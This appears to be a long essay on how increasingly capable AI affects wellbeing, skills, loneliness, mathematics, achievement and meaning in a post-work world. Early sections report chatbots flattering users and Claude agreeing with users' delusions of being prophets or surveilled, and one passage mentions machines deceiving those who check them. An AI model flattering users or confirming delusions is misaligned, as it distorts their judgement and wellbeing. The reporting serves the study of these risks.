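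Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT (2025) used electrodes on the scalp to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine, and one had no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from what they had just written. The researchers called the downside of this reduced effort "cognitive debt". In a final session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and their connectivity remained weaker than that of people who had written without help from the beginning.

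Only 18 people took part in that session, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes, and only half of them had been using ChatGPT. In a comment on the brain-recording study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also criticise its analysis of the recordings, inconsistencies in its reported results, and a lack of detail about its methods. Weaker connectivity during an easier task isn't a sign of damage, just as taking a taxi uses the legs less than walking does but doesn't hurt them. The trouble with quotations is easier to interpret, since people tend to remember little of a text they didn't write.

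In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They checked whether each conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace her moral judgement with the AI's, or lead her to hand over personal decisions that ought to reflect her own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorting the user's view of reality (for example, by confirming a delusion), appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three, compared with under 1% of those about software.

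Some users had Claude write every message in a courtship, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and set how many hours to wait before replying. A few users who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Other users became convinced that they were prophets or that the government was watching them, and Claude agreed.

Sharma and colleagues mostly counted risks because a conversation rarely shows what the user did next. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. At 100 million conversations a day, the figure they use for illustration, that would be 48,000 a day. These numbers depend on the model that classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one step of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four steps, so they could still often disagree about what counts as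 moderate. Anthropic, which makes Claude, employs some of the researchers, and outsiders can't examine the conversations.

Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to average ones. An experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, suggests why. They found that chatbots endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than other people did. People who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted it more than a less flattering one and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' approval could therefore worsen those users' judgement.

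### Company from a machine

Talking to a chatbot can briefly relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session. The control group also became less lonely, perhaps because taking part in a study gave them some company, but the chatbot users were less lonely than the control group on most days.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a much larger trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and also randomly assigned what to talk about. Voice seemed slightly better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but that advantage faded among heavy users. People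 who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable.

The last result may mean that heavy use makes people lonely, or that lonely people use chatbots more. The researchers didn't decide how much each person used the chatbot, so the trial can't show which explanation is right. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without one. Most participants used it for only a few minutes a day.

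*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. On average, Replika made no significant difference to their social lives or relationships. People who wanted more company tended to think of Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had a greater effect on how they got on with family and friends.

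Talking to a chatbot for ten minutes a day is unlikely to replace a friendship. The people most at risk choose to spend hours with one, and researchers can't ethically assign anyone to do that for years. The effect depends largely on what the chatbot replaces. A housebound widower who would otherwise watch television might lose nothing, but a shy teenager who stays home from a party to use a chatbot loses a chance to practise talking to people who can disagree with her, get bored or need something in return. All three trials studied adults for no more than a month, so they provide little evidence about children who grow up with an endlessly patient companion.

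Even if AI companions reliably made lonely people happier, someone who values friendship for its own sake would still ask whether a person can be friends with a machine that may feel nothing for her.

### When a lost skill matters

*Who's in Charge?* argues that people can lose a skill without losing control of their lives. A sailor who uses satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars, but she can still go where she wants. The US Navy has found that it needs some people with this skill. Its academy had dropped lessons in celestial navigation but brought them back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals. That doesn't mean every weekend sailor should learn it. When a skill is only a backup, it may be enough for a few people to keep practising it, provided they can reach everyone else in time.

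A skill that people need for checking a machine is harder to give up. Suppose an AI misses 100 tumours in a large batch of scans, and a radiologist who reviews them catches 80, leaving 20 patients undiagnosed. If years of relying on the AI reduce her catch to 40, she leaves 60 undiagnosed. With a better AI that misses only ten tumours, the same loss of skill raises the number of undiagnosed patients from two to six. Her decline still harms patients, but six is far fewer than the 20 whom she and the old AI missed before her skill declined. As machines improve, it may be worth accepting some loss of skill to get a better one.

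This reasoning fails if one rare mistake could kill thousands of people, or if the machine were deceiving the people who check it, because a low error rate would then be little comfort. A programmer who can't find errors in code would struggle to notice either problem, so the widest gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz is also the most worrying.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job, taking over when the machine fails, and deprives them of the practice they need to do it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew put a working aircraft into a stall and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. Regulators later required airline pilots to practise stall recovery in simulators.

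Some skills can be forgotten with little harm, such as long division, if nobody needs to do it by hand and doing it doesn't help anyone understand anything else. With other skills, it's hard to tell in advance whether losing them would matter. People often discover what they think by trying to write it down, so writing essays may still be useful when a machine can write better ones. Someone who stopped writing them might find it harder to tell whether the machine's essay was right.

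### From fifteen minutes to a lifetime

Most of these experiments lasted between fifteen minutes and a few weeks. Even the three-year Japanese study followed doctors who had trained without AI. A generation that used capable machines from early childhood could fare much worse, because they would have no earlier skill to recover. Schools could also adapt, as the Harvard and Nigerian trials suggest they might, and the children could learn more than their parents did.

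The tools are also changing. Shen and Tamkin tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, through a chat window where programmers had to explain what they wanted. They expect people to lose more skill with agents that do a whole task alone, because people learn something by working out what to ask. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiment didn't test it.

A bigger limitation is that nearly all of the skill studies measured how people performed without the AI, which they would normally still have after a singularity. Low scores would matter if the machines failed or if people needed to check their work, but they are weak evidence of how well someone's life would go on an ordinary day.

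These studies also took place in a world where employers pay for skills and schools test them. If machines did all the work, people would lose much of their present reason to put up with the boredom and frustration of learning. None of the experiments tested that situation, and its effect on skills could be much larger than a 17% drop on a mathematics test. A superintelligent tutor could probably teach anyone who wanted to learn, and people with long, healthy lives would have plenty of time, but they would still need a reason to do the exercises themselves.

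## Do human activities lose their value when machines do them better?

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The board game Go has far more possible positions, and its best human players stayed ahead of machines until March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, by four games to one. Machines have been the best players of both games since then.

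### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess is thriving even though machines play it better than people do. Chess.com, the largest website for playing it, passed 100 million registered accounts in 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are idle, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* probably brought in more newcomers than any computer did, but people clearly don't give up a game just because a machine can beat them. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* observes that contests between people and machines have become pointless. Yet large audiences still watch Magnus Carlsen play other people, even though a free program on their phones could improve on his moves. The effect on Go is harder to judge because the number of players in Japan had been falling for decades before AlphaGo, so any later decline there may have little to do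 with machines.

Professional Go players improved after programs began to beat them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to compare each player's chance of winning after the move he chose with his chance after the move the program would have chosen. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo's victory. Players also tried more new moves, and these tended to be good. Because a program judged the moves, players who copied programs were likely to score well. But copying programs is also a good way to win, since they beat all human players.

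Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, who studied about 750,000 moves by professional Go players from 2015 to 2019, found the largest gains in the early part of the game and among younger players. Openings are the easiest part of the game to memorise at home. Go players also have a strong reason to learn from AI because they can't use it during tournaments, whereas some doctors can use it as they work.

Studying with computers has made chess less enjoyable for some top players. Leading players spend much of their time memorising computer analysis of openings. Carlsen announced in 2022 that he had no motivation to defend his world title again, and he has since promoted a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memory matters less.

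Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He was also in a long dispute with South Korea's professional association, so AI may not have been his only reason. But in 2024 he told the *New York Times* that after losing to AlphaGo he could no longer enjoy the game.

Most Go players already knew that thousands of people could beat them, so AlphaGo changed less for them than it did for Lee. Machines seem to do the most harm to people whose sense of purpose depends on being the best or on doing something nobody else can do. Few Go players are in that position, but many researchers are, because they normally work on questions that nobody can yet answer, as mathematicians do.

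### Mathematics in 2026

In December 2025, the French Fields Medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Ten months later, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results, in which he found 16 problems from his own area. Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* quotes him as saying, "They have annihilated my field of research," and reports that he had cried loudly enough to wake his daughter.

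On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had been looking for cases in which the equations break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed OpenAI's 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. The proof still has no formal recognition.

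People were close to a solution too. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem with AI's help. OpenAI said it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were near an answer, and it reportedly used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Buckmaster said OpenAI had reached its answer by the same route he and Alpöge had been following. Some critics accused OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which the company strongly denies.

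The collection that upset Duminil-Copin followed on 6 October. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts containing the results it judged significant enough to publish. Computers have checked some of the proofs line by line, but nobody has fully checked others. OpenAI has already retracted some papers because of mistakes. The company says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises people to treat that claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model.

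On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof. They used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

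A checker can't tell whether the code states the right theorem, so someone also has to compare that statement with the original problem. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two further tools confirmed that the code's statement matched the library's own statement of the hypothesis. Within a week, a team at Anthropic had cut the proof to 76,000 lines. There is now very little reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true, but nobody yet fully understands why. The Clay Institute, which wrote its rules before AI could do such things, hasn't decided whether to award the prize.

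### What mathematicians say they have lost

Some mathematicians no longer feel needed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, writes that he doesn't expect his help to be needed to prove a theorem ever again. A doctoral student told the mathematician Kevin Buzzard that ChatGPT had solved, on its first try, a step the student was stuck on, and that this raised doubts about the point of it all.

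Others complain that they have learned too little. In October, the Fields medallist Terence Tao guessed that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2050. After Alpöge proved it, Tao acknowledged the progress but said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it, and compared it to "strip-mining the landscape", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, gives a smaller example. Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a record elliptic curve of rank 29, meaning that its rational points have an unusually rich structure. They could explain geometrically where the curve came from. Curves of rank 30 and 31 have since appeared with equations but without such an explanation.

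*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao 2026), written before the Navier–Stokes announcement, explains how this could happen. Mathematicians have many aims, including solving problems, inventing techniques, training students and understanding the world. In the past, solving a hard problem usually advanced the other aims too, so rewarding people mainly for solving problems did little harm. AI can now solve problems without advancing the other aims. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for what he calls digestion, which means explaining a result, refereeing it and fitting it into textbooks. He would also treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has checked it.

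The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and claim that an argument isn't a proof unless people can share it and gain understanding from it. By this standard, nobody has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis. The disagreement is partly about what the word "proof" means, since we now know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why.

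She may not have to wait long, because Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already written a guide to the original proof and an outline of the shorter one, and AI systems will probably get better at explaining themselves. Mathematicians could then understand far more than they would have discovered alone. Buzzard is looking forward to this. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), he says he wakes up every morning excited about the future of mathematics, even though a month earlier Anthropic had beaten him to a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he had been leading a project to produce. Better explanations would answer Tao's complaint but not Aaronson's, and they might make Aaronson's worse, because people would no longer be needed even to explain the results.

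### A theorem can be discovered only once

Richard Borcherds, also a Fields medallist, admits that AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does. He expects people to keep doing mathematics anyway, as they have kept playing chess. He is probably right about the pleasure of solving problems. A teenager who works out for herself why there are infinitely many primes can be delighted, even though Euclid proved it more than two thousand years ago.

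But games and research have different aims. In chess, nobody needs the checkmate itself, and the players can always start again. Research also aims at a result that people want regardless of who finds it, and someone can find it for the first time only once.

Alessandro Masullo worked on the Riemann hypothesis for nearly 12 years without AI, and released an incomplete proof on the same day as Alpöge. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, considered the draft credible, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). If Masullo completes the proof, he will have done all the work he would have done without Claude, but he won't have settled the question. His work might still be valuable, since a second proof can be easier to follow or introduce a method that solves other problems. But if he wanted to be the person who found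 out whether the hypothesis is true, he can't try again, as a chess player can by starting a new game.

The people who use a result, however, benefit from it whether a human or a machine finds it. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* gives the example of compressed sensing, a mathematical technique that has shortened MRI scans by letting the scanner build an image from far fewer measurements. If a machine could have found the technique ten years earlier, holding it back so that mathematicians could find it themselves would have made many frightened children lie still for longer.

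Chess and mathematics also differ in what people will pay for. Chess professionals can earn a living because spectators want to watch people play. Universities and governments pay mathematicians to find things out and to teach, and few people would pay to watch them do it. Ken Ono, who left academia for an AI start-up, told students at Berkeley in September that they might be graduating into a profession that might not exist. Many could still do mathematics for pleasure, but they would need another income or a share of the wealth machines produced.

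### Who achieved the proof?

In the objective-list theories of wellbeing, achievement is one of the things that make a life go well. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) gives the most developed account of what it is. On her view, every achievement consists of a process and a product, and has to meet two conditions:

1. **Difficulty.** The process must take a great deal of effort.
2. **Competent causation.** The person must bring about the product while understanding well enough how her actions lead to it.

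The second condition excludes luck. If a man typed at random for years and happened to produce a proof, he would have worked hard, but the proof wouldn't be his achievement. Bradford doesn't require the product to be valuable in itself, so reaching the top of a mountain can be an achievement even if there is nothing useful there. Difficulty depends on the effort a person has to make, so climbing the mountain is no less an achievement if a helicopter can land on the summit. Her theory therefore implies that machines don't devalue what people still do for themselves.

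In "Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap", John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2021) argue that as machines do more of a job, the worker's contribution may become too small for her to claim the result as her achievement. Even if the result is excellent, nobody can properly be proud of it. They call this an "achievement gap". It mirrors what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no person is clearly to blame.

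The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with AI, falls partly into this gap. He worked on it for months and steered the project towards a promising approach, so he made an effort and knew much of what he was doing. But he admits that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he hadn't mastered some of the mathematics. According to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he credits Claude with choosing the length of a chain of operations in the argument, and the final result depends on that choice. By Bradford's account, Alpöge achieved the early parts of the proof much more fully than the late ones.

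The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz described Alpöge and Claude as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. A jockey who wins a race has achieved something difficult, even though the horse did the running. Alpöge's achievement may likewise have been to guide Claude to a proof. That skill was rare in 2026 but might soon be common or unnecessary.

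For a proof found by AI, the gap is almost complete. If OpenAI's account of its 722 manuscripts is right, an employee typed a problem into a model and received a paper some hours later. That takes hardly any effort and no understanding of the proof. The engineers achieved something very difficult in building the model, but that is different from proving the theorems, which most of them couldn't explain. Whether the model itself achieved anything depends on whether it makes an effort in Bradford's sense, and even if it does, the achievement isn't part of any human's life.

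One possible reply is that people can share in what a team achieves. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) compares the change in mathematics to the one in physics, where experiments such as ATLAS have thousands of authors. No physicist on ATLAS understands every part of the detector, yet each can take some pride in its discoveries. But together the physicists understand the whole experiment, and it would fail if enough of them left. A team whose machine could do better alone would not need its human members, who would be more like a child helping to carry a suitcase that her father is already holding.

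The gap also leaves room for new achievements. Someone who works for a year to understand a machine's proof, and then explains it clearly enough for others to use, meets both of Bradford's conditions, with an explanation rather than a proof as her product. Tao's proposal to reward digestion would encourage this work, at least until machines explain proofs better than people do.

### If everything became a game

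Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a philosophical dialogue about what people would do if machines did everything. Suits first has to say what a game is, because Ludwig Wittgenstein had famously doubted that all games have anything in common. His short answer is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full definition has four parts, which golf illustrates:

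- **A goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game.** The golfer wants the ball to be in the hole.
- **Means that the rules allow.** She may hit the ball with a club.
- **Rules that forbid easier means.** She may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
- **A particular reason for accepting the rules.** She accepts them because they make the game possible.

Suits then imagines a utopia in which machines supply every material want, nobody is lonely or unhappy, and scientists have already discovered everything. He argues that only game-playing would be left to do, and that even carpentry and science would become games. A man could still build a house by hand, but he would be overcoming unnecessary obstacles, since he could have a perfect house at once. A woman who wanted to investigate a scientific question could refuse to look up the answer, as people do with crosswords.

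Members of the Association for Human Mathematics promise not to publish AI-generated work, and some give up AI in their research altogether. Whether a mathematician who does this is already playing a game depends on her reason. If she thinks people understand only what they have struggled with, she isn't playing a game, because she sees the slow way as the best way to reach her goal. She is playing one if she gives up AI because she loves searching for proofs. A superintelligent tutor that could give her the same understanding in an afternoon would remove the first reason but not the second.

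In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher defends a future much like the one Suits describes. He thinks automation will increasingly separate what people do from the results that matter to the world, and that people should welcome a life of low-stakes activities. He calls this a "virtual" utopia, but it needn't involve computers, and a football match would count. People who play games can master a craft, make friends, and show courage and fairness. Unlike Nozick's floating bodies, they really do these things. A woman who wins a chess tournament has beaten real opponents by her own skill. Bradford's conditions for achievement don't require a useful product, so a utopia of games could be full of achievements.

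A common objection is that games get their value from serious pursuits. On this view, people admire foresight in a chess player and nerve in a climber because those qualities matter in war, medicine and business. If they stopped mattering there, they would come to seem as trivial as a talent for balancing spoons. Go gives this objection little support. Machines have played it better than people since 2016, and hardly anyone plays it as training for something else, yet players still admire a brilliant move. But those players live in a world where thinking well is useful, so their experience can't show how people would feel about games if machines did everything better.

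Suits himself was uneasy about this. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people in utopia begin to persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than the machines' houses and that scientists need to solve old problems again. They come to see the computers as enemies, ban them, and eventually forget that they are playing. The Grasshopper fears that if someone told them the truth, they would feel their lives had been worth nothing.

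The philosopher Thomas Hurka takes a more moderate view in "Games and the Good" (2006). He agrees with Suits that doing something difficult is good in itself, but thinks it is better when the goal is also worth reaching for its own sake. A doctor who finds a cure after years of work has achieved more than a chess champion who worked equally hard. On Hurka's view, a utopia of games would contain many good lives but lack the best kind of achievement. That would be a real loss, but avoiding it would mean leaving problems unsolved so that people could solve them. Nearly everyone, including most oncologists, would be worse off if we left cancer uncured to give oncologists something important to do.

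## What would people live for if nothing needed doing?

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in the most advanced countries would be four to eight times better off within a century. He thought they might then share the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks, mostly because they would still want something to do. Humanity's "permanent problem" would be how to use its free time well.

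Keynes dreaded the change to a life without necessary work, because he thought people had been striving for so long that they would struggle to stop within a few decades. He feared a general "nervous breakdown", like the one he saw in wealthy men's wives, who no longer needed to cook or clean but had found nothing they enjoyed more. He called the idle rich an advance guard for everyone else, and thought most of them had failed disastrously.

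His economic forecast has held up well. British output per person has already more than quadrupled since 1930, and Pecchi and Piga, in *Revisiting Keynes*, count the rise in living standards among the things he got right. But full-time employees in Britain still work about 37 hours a week, down from about 47 when he was writing. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then.

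Keynes noticed another reason people might keep working. Some needs, such as food, have a limit, but the desire to be better off than others may not. People have also taken some of their extra leisure as longer schooling and retirement, which figures for weekly hours don't include.

Few people have yet faced Keynes's permanent problem, so his fears about it remain largely untested. The closest evidence comes from people who lost their jobs, retired, or received enough money to work less.

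### The village that lost its mill

The textile mill that supported Marienthal, a village near Vienna, had closed by 1930. When researchers arrived in the autumn of 1931, three-quarters of the families depended on unemployment insurance, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020). Before the closure, the village had been lively, with a workers' library, clubs and eager readers of left-wing newspapers.

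According to Kontrast.at, many people at the time expected the unemployed to use their free time to educate themselves, or perhaps to start a revolution. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel tested this in *Marienthal* by collecting diaries, library records, and records of how Marienthal's residents spent their time and what they ate. They found that residents borrowed about half as many books in 1931 as in 1929, even though the library had stopped charging. They concluded that long unemployment had made people apathetic, so that they no longer used even the few opportunities they had left.

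The women had lost their wages but still had families to look after, while many of the men could hardly say how they had spent the day. This suggests that people benefit from having things they must do. But poverty probably explains much of the apathy. The families with the best morale averaged about 34 schillings a month per adult, while the apathetic ones averaged about 19. The benefit rules also discouraged useful work, since a man could lose his benefit for felling trees in return for firewood.

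Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) reviews a job guarantee experiment in Marienthal that offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident from 2020. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had more structure in their days, more contact with others and a stronger sense of shared purpose. They also had more money, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the work.

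### Money without the loss of a job

Unlike a mill closure, a basic-income trial gives people money and lets them keep their jobs. In the largest American trial, which OpenResearch studied, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%.

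*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job or be looking for one. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in exercise, childcare or self-improvement. But OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients valued work about 2% more highly than the control group did, and some told interviewers that relying on others made them feel guilty.

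Recipients felt much less stressed at first, but this didn't last. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the payments did not improve mental health after the first year.

A German trial had much better results. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who did not. All were between 21 and 40, and lived alone on below-average incomes when the trial began. The money raised recipients' sense of purpose by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile, and their life satisfaction by 0.43, enough to reach about the 66th. The overall improvement in wellbeing had hardly faded 18 months after the last payment.

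Bohmann and colleagues think the American payments had less effect because recipients shared them with households of three people on average, while each German recipient controlled the whole amount. Germany's health insurance and welfare system may also have helped. These are reasonable guesses, but the trials differed in too many ways to show which explanation is right, and the German trial had only 107 recipients.

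The German recipients became happier without giving up work. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, found no fall in employment, and DW reports that recipients kept working an average of 40 hours a week. Some of the benefit may have come from feeling less trapped. In WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), Susann Fiedler, one of the researchers, argues that simply being able to leave a job changes how people experience it.

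Lottery winners have more freedom to stop working, since nobody can take the money back after three years, but most keep working. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners' earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize a year, so someone who won $1 million would earn about $10,000 less a year. In another Swedish study, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) found that large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives but had no clear effect on their mental health.

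### Income, status and the work itself

Marie Jahoda later argued that a job gives people five things besides pay: structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity.

Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) tested whether work has benefits beyond income by randomly assigning 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to a paid job, a weekly payment of the same value without a job, or neither. The job improved their mental wellbeing much more than the money alone did. Two-thirds of the people with jobs were willing to go on working without pay. This is good evidence that work itself can help people, but refugees in a camp have very little else to do. A job might matter less to people who have hobbies, social groups and the freedom to travel.

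Status matters too. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. They became considerably more satisfied with their lives even though their daily routines barely changed, probably because people expect a man of fifty to have a job but don't expect a pensioner to. If nobody worked, people would have no reason to feel ashamed of being jobless.

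Being out of work would also be less lonely if everyone else were free. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim (2014) found that unemployed Americans' happiness rises at weekends almost as much as workers' does, probably because their friends and families are free then. In a society without jobs, friends and families could be free on any day.

These studies make a world without work look less bleak than Marienthal did. If people had enough money, which depends on how governments share the gains, much of what makes unemployment miserable might disappear. Clubs, sports and classes could provide structure and company. It is much harder to tell whether people would miss being needed, because everyone in these studies still lived in a world that needed human effort. Retired people look after grandchildren and sick friends. Lottery winners grew up expecting to earn a living, and the people in the basic-income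 trials knew they would soon have to earn one again. No study has followed people raised without any prospect of being useful.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do if the development of superintelligence went well. He describes a post-instrumental condition, in which nobody's effort is needed and people can redesign their own bodies and minds.

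In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom separates two problems. One is shallow redundancy, in which machines have taken all the jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by creating a culture of leisure, in which schools and communities teach them to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation. They would still have reasons to do many things for themselves. For example, they would have to exercise to get fit and study to speak Italian.

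Under deep redundancy, she would lose those reasons as well. Tiny robots could condition her muscles while she slept, and a machine could edit her brain so that she woke up speaking Italian. She could still go running or learn verbs, but only because she enjoyed it, since she could get the same results without the effort.

Even parents might become redundant. Lederman's *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* describes Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might hand their children over to robots that were better teachers and never lost their temper. On this view, a father who insisted on raising his child himself would be putting his own wishes before the child's welfare.

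Much of this may never be possible. Nobody knows whether a machine could add a language to someone's brain without changing much else about her. Shallow redundancy requires far less advanced technology, so people will probably face it first, if they face either problem.

### What Bostrom thinks people could do

Bostrom is mostly optimistic about life in such a world. People who could safely alter their brains need never be bored, and could feel far more joy than anyone can now. Many people would object, as they do to Nozick's experience machine, that feeling good isn't enough. Bostrom answers that people could also enjoy things that deserve to be enjoyed. With better minds, they could understand music, literature and science more deeply than any scholar alive today. Profound discoveries might run out after some centuries, but Bostrom, like Fischer, thinks that simple pleasures such as a cup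 of tea would not.

People who want something to strive for could take on what Bostrom calls artificial purposes, which are goals they adopt or receive from someone else to have something to aim at. Suits's games are the clearest example. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander describes another, in which one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb really matters to someone. He finds this gimmicky and suggests that playing for a team the whole community cares about would be more natural.

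Ties to other people and to traditions could provide purposes that seem less artificial. Suppose a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her. A machine could keep a perfect record of her life, but only her family could fulfil that wish. It also matters who apologises to a friend, keeps a promise or fasts on a holy day, so a machine couldn't do these things for us, however capable it was. This seems to be Bostrom's most promising remedy, because people already care a great deal about such things and wouldn't have to invent a reason for doing them.

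It also casts doubt on his view of parents. A child who wants her father to read to her at bedtime isn't looking for the best reader. Lederman suggests that everyday care may be worth more from a person than from a robot, even if the robot does it better. The argument is weaker when a parent does serious harm. If a father's temper frightened his daughter, his wish to bring her up himself would be a poor reason to refuse help. And children who had grown up with endlessly patient machines might not want their fathers to read to them.

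Alexander doubts that sport and religion would survive as well as Bostrom hopes. If scientists could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift next year, holding the contest would have little point. If superintelligent minds could establish which religion was true, some believers would lose their faith, and for the rest, worship might become a routine duty, like paying taxes. People could protect some of the uncertainty by agreeing not to make the predictions, as readers avoid spoilers. Agreeing on what counted as fair competition would be harder once everyone could redesign their bodies.

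Bostrom also mentions places where the powers of utopia wouldn't work, so a climber who fell there could die. Alexander likes this idea but asks what should happen if an injured climber changes his mind and calls for help. If machines rescue him, the danger was never quite real, but if they refuse, they let him die to protect an experience he no longer wants. Most people would surely want the machines to save him. An activity can also be absorbing without being deadly.

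### Can a life have meaning if it produces nothing?

Even a busy and joyful life might lack meaning. In *Meaning in Life* (2013), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz gives one of the best-known accounts of what meaning is. He argues, roughly, that a person's life is more meaningful the more she uses her reason to engage positively with the most fundamental parts of human existence, which he groups under the good, the true and the beautiful. Nelson Mandela's fight against injustice, Charles Darwin's work on evolution and Pablo Picasso's painting all gave their lives a great deal of meaning. On this theory, feeling that one's life is meaningful isn't enough, so a drug that produced the feeling wouldn't make a life more meaningful.

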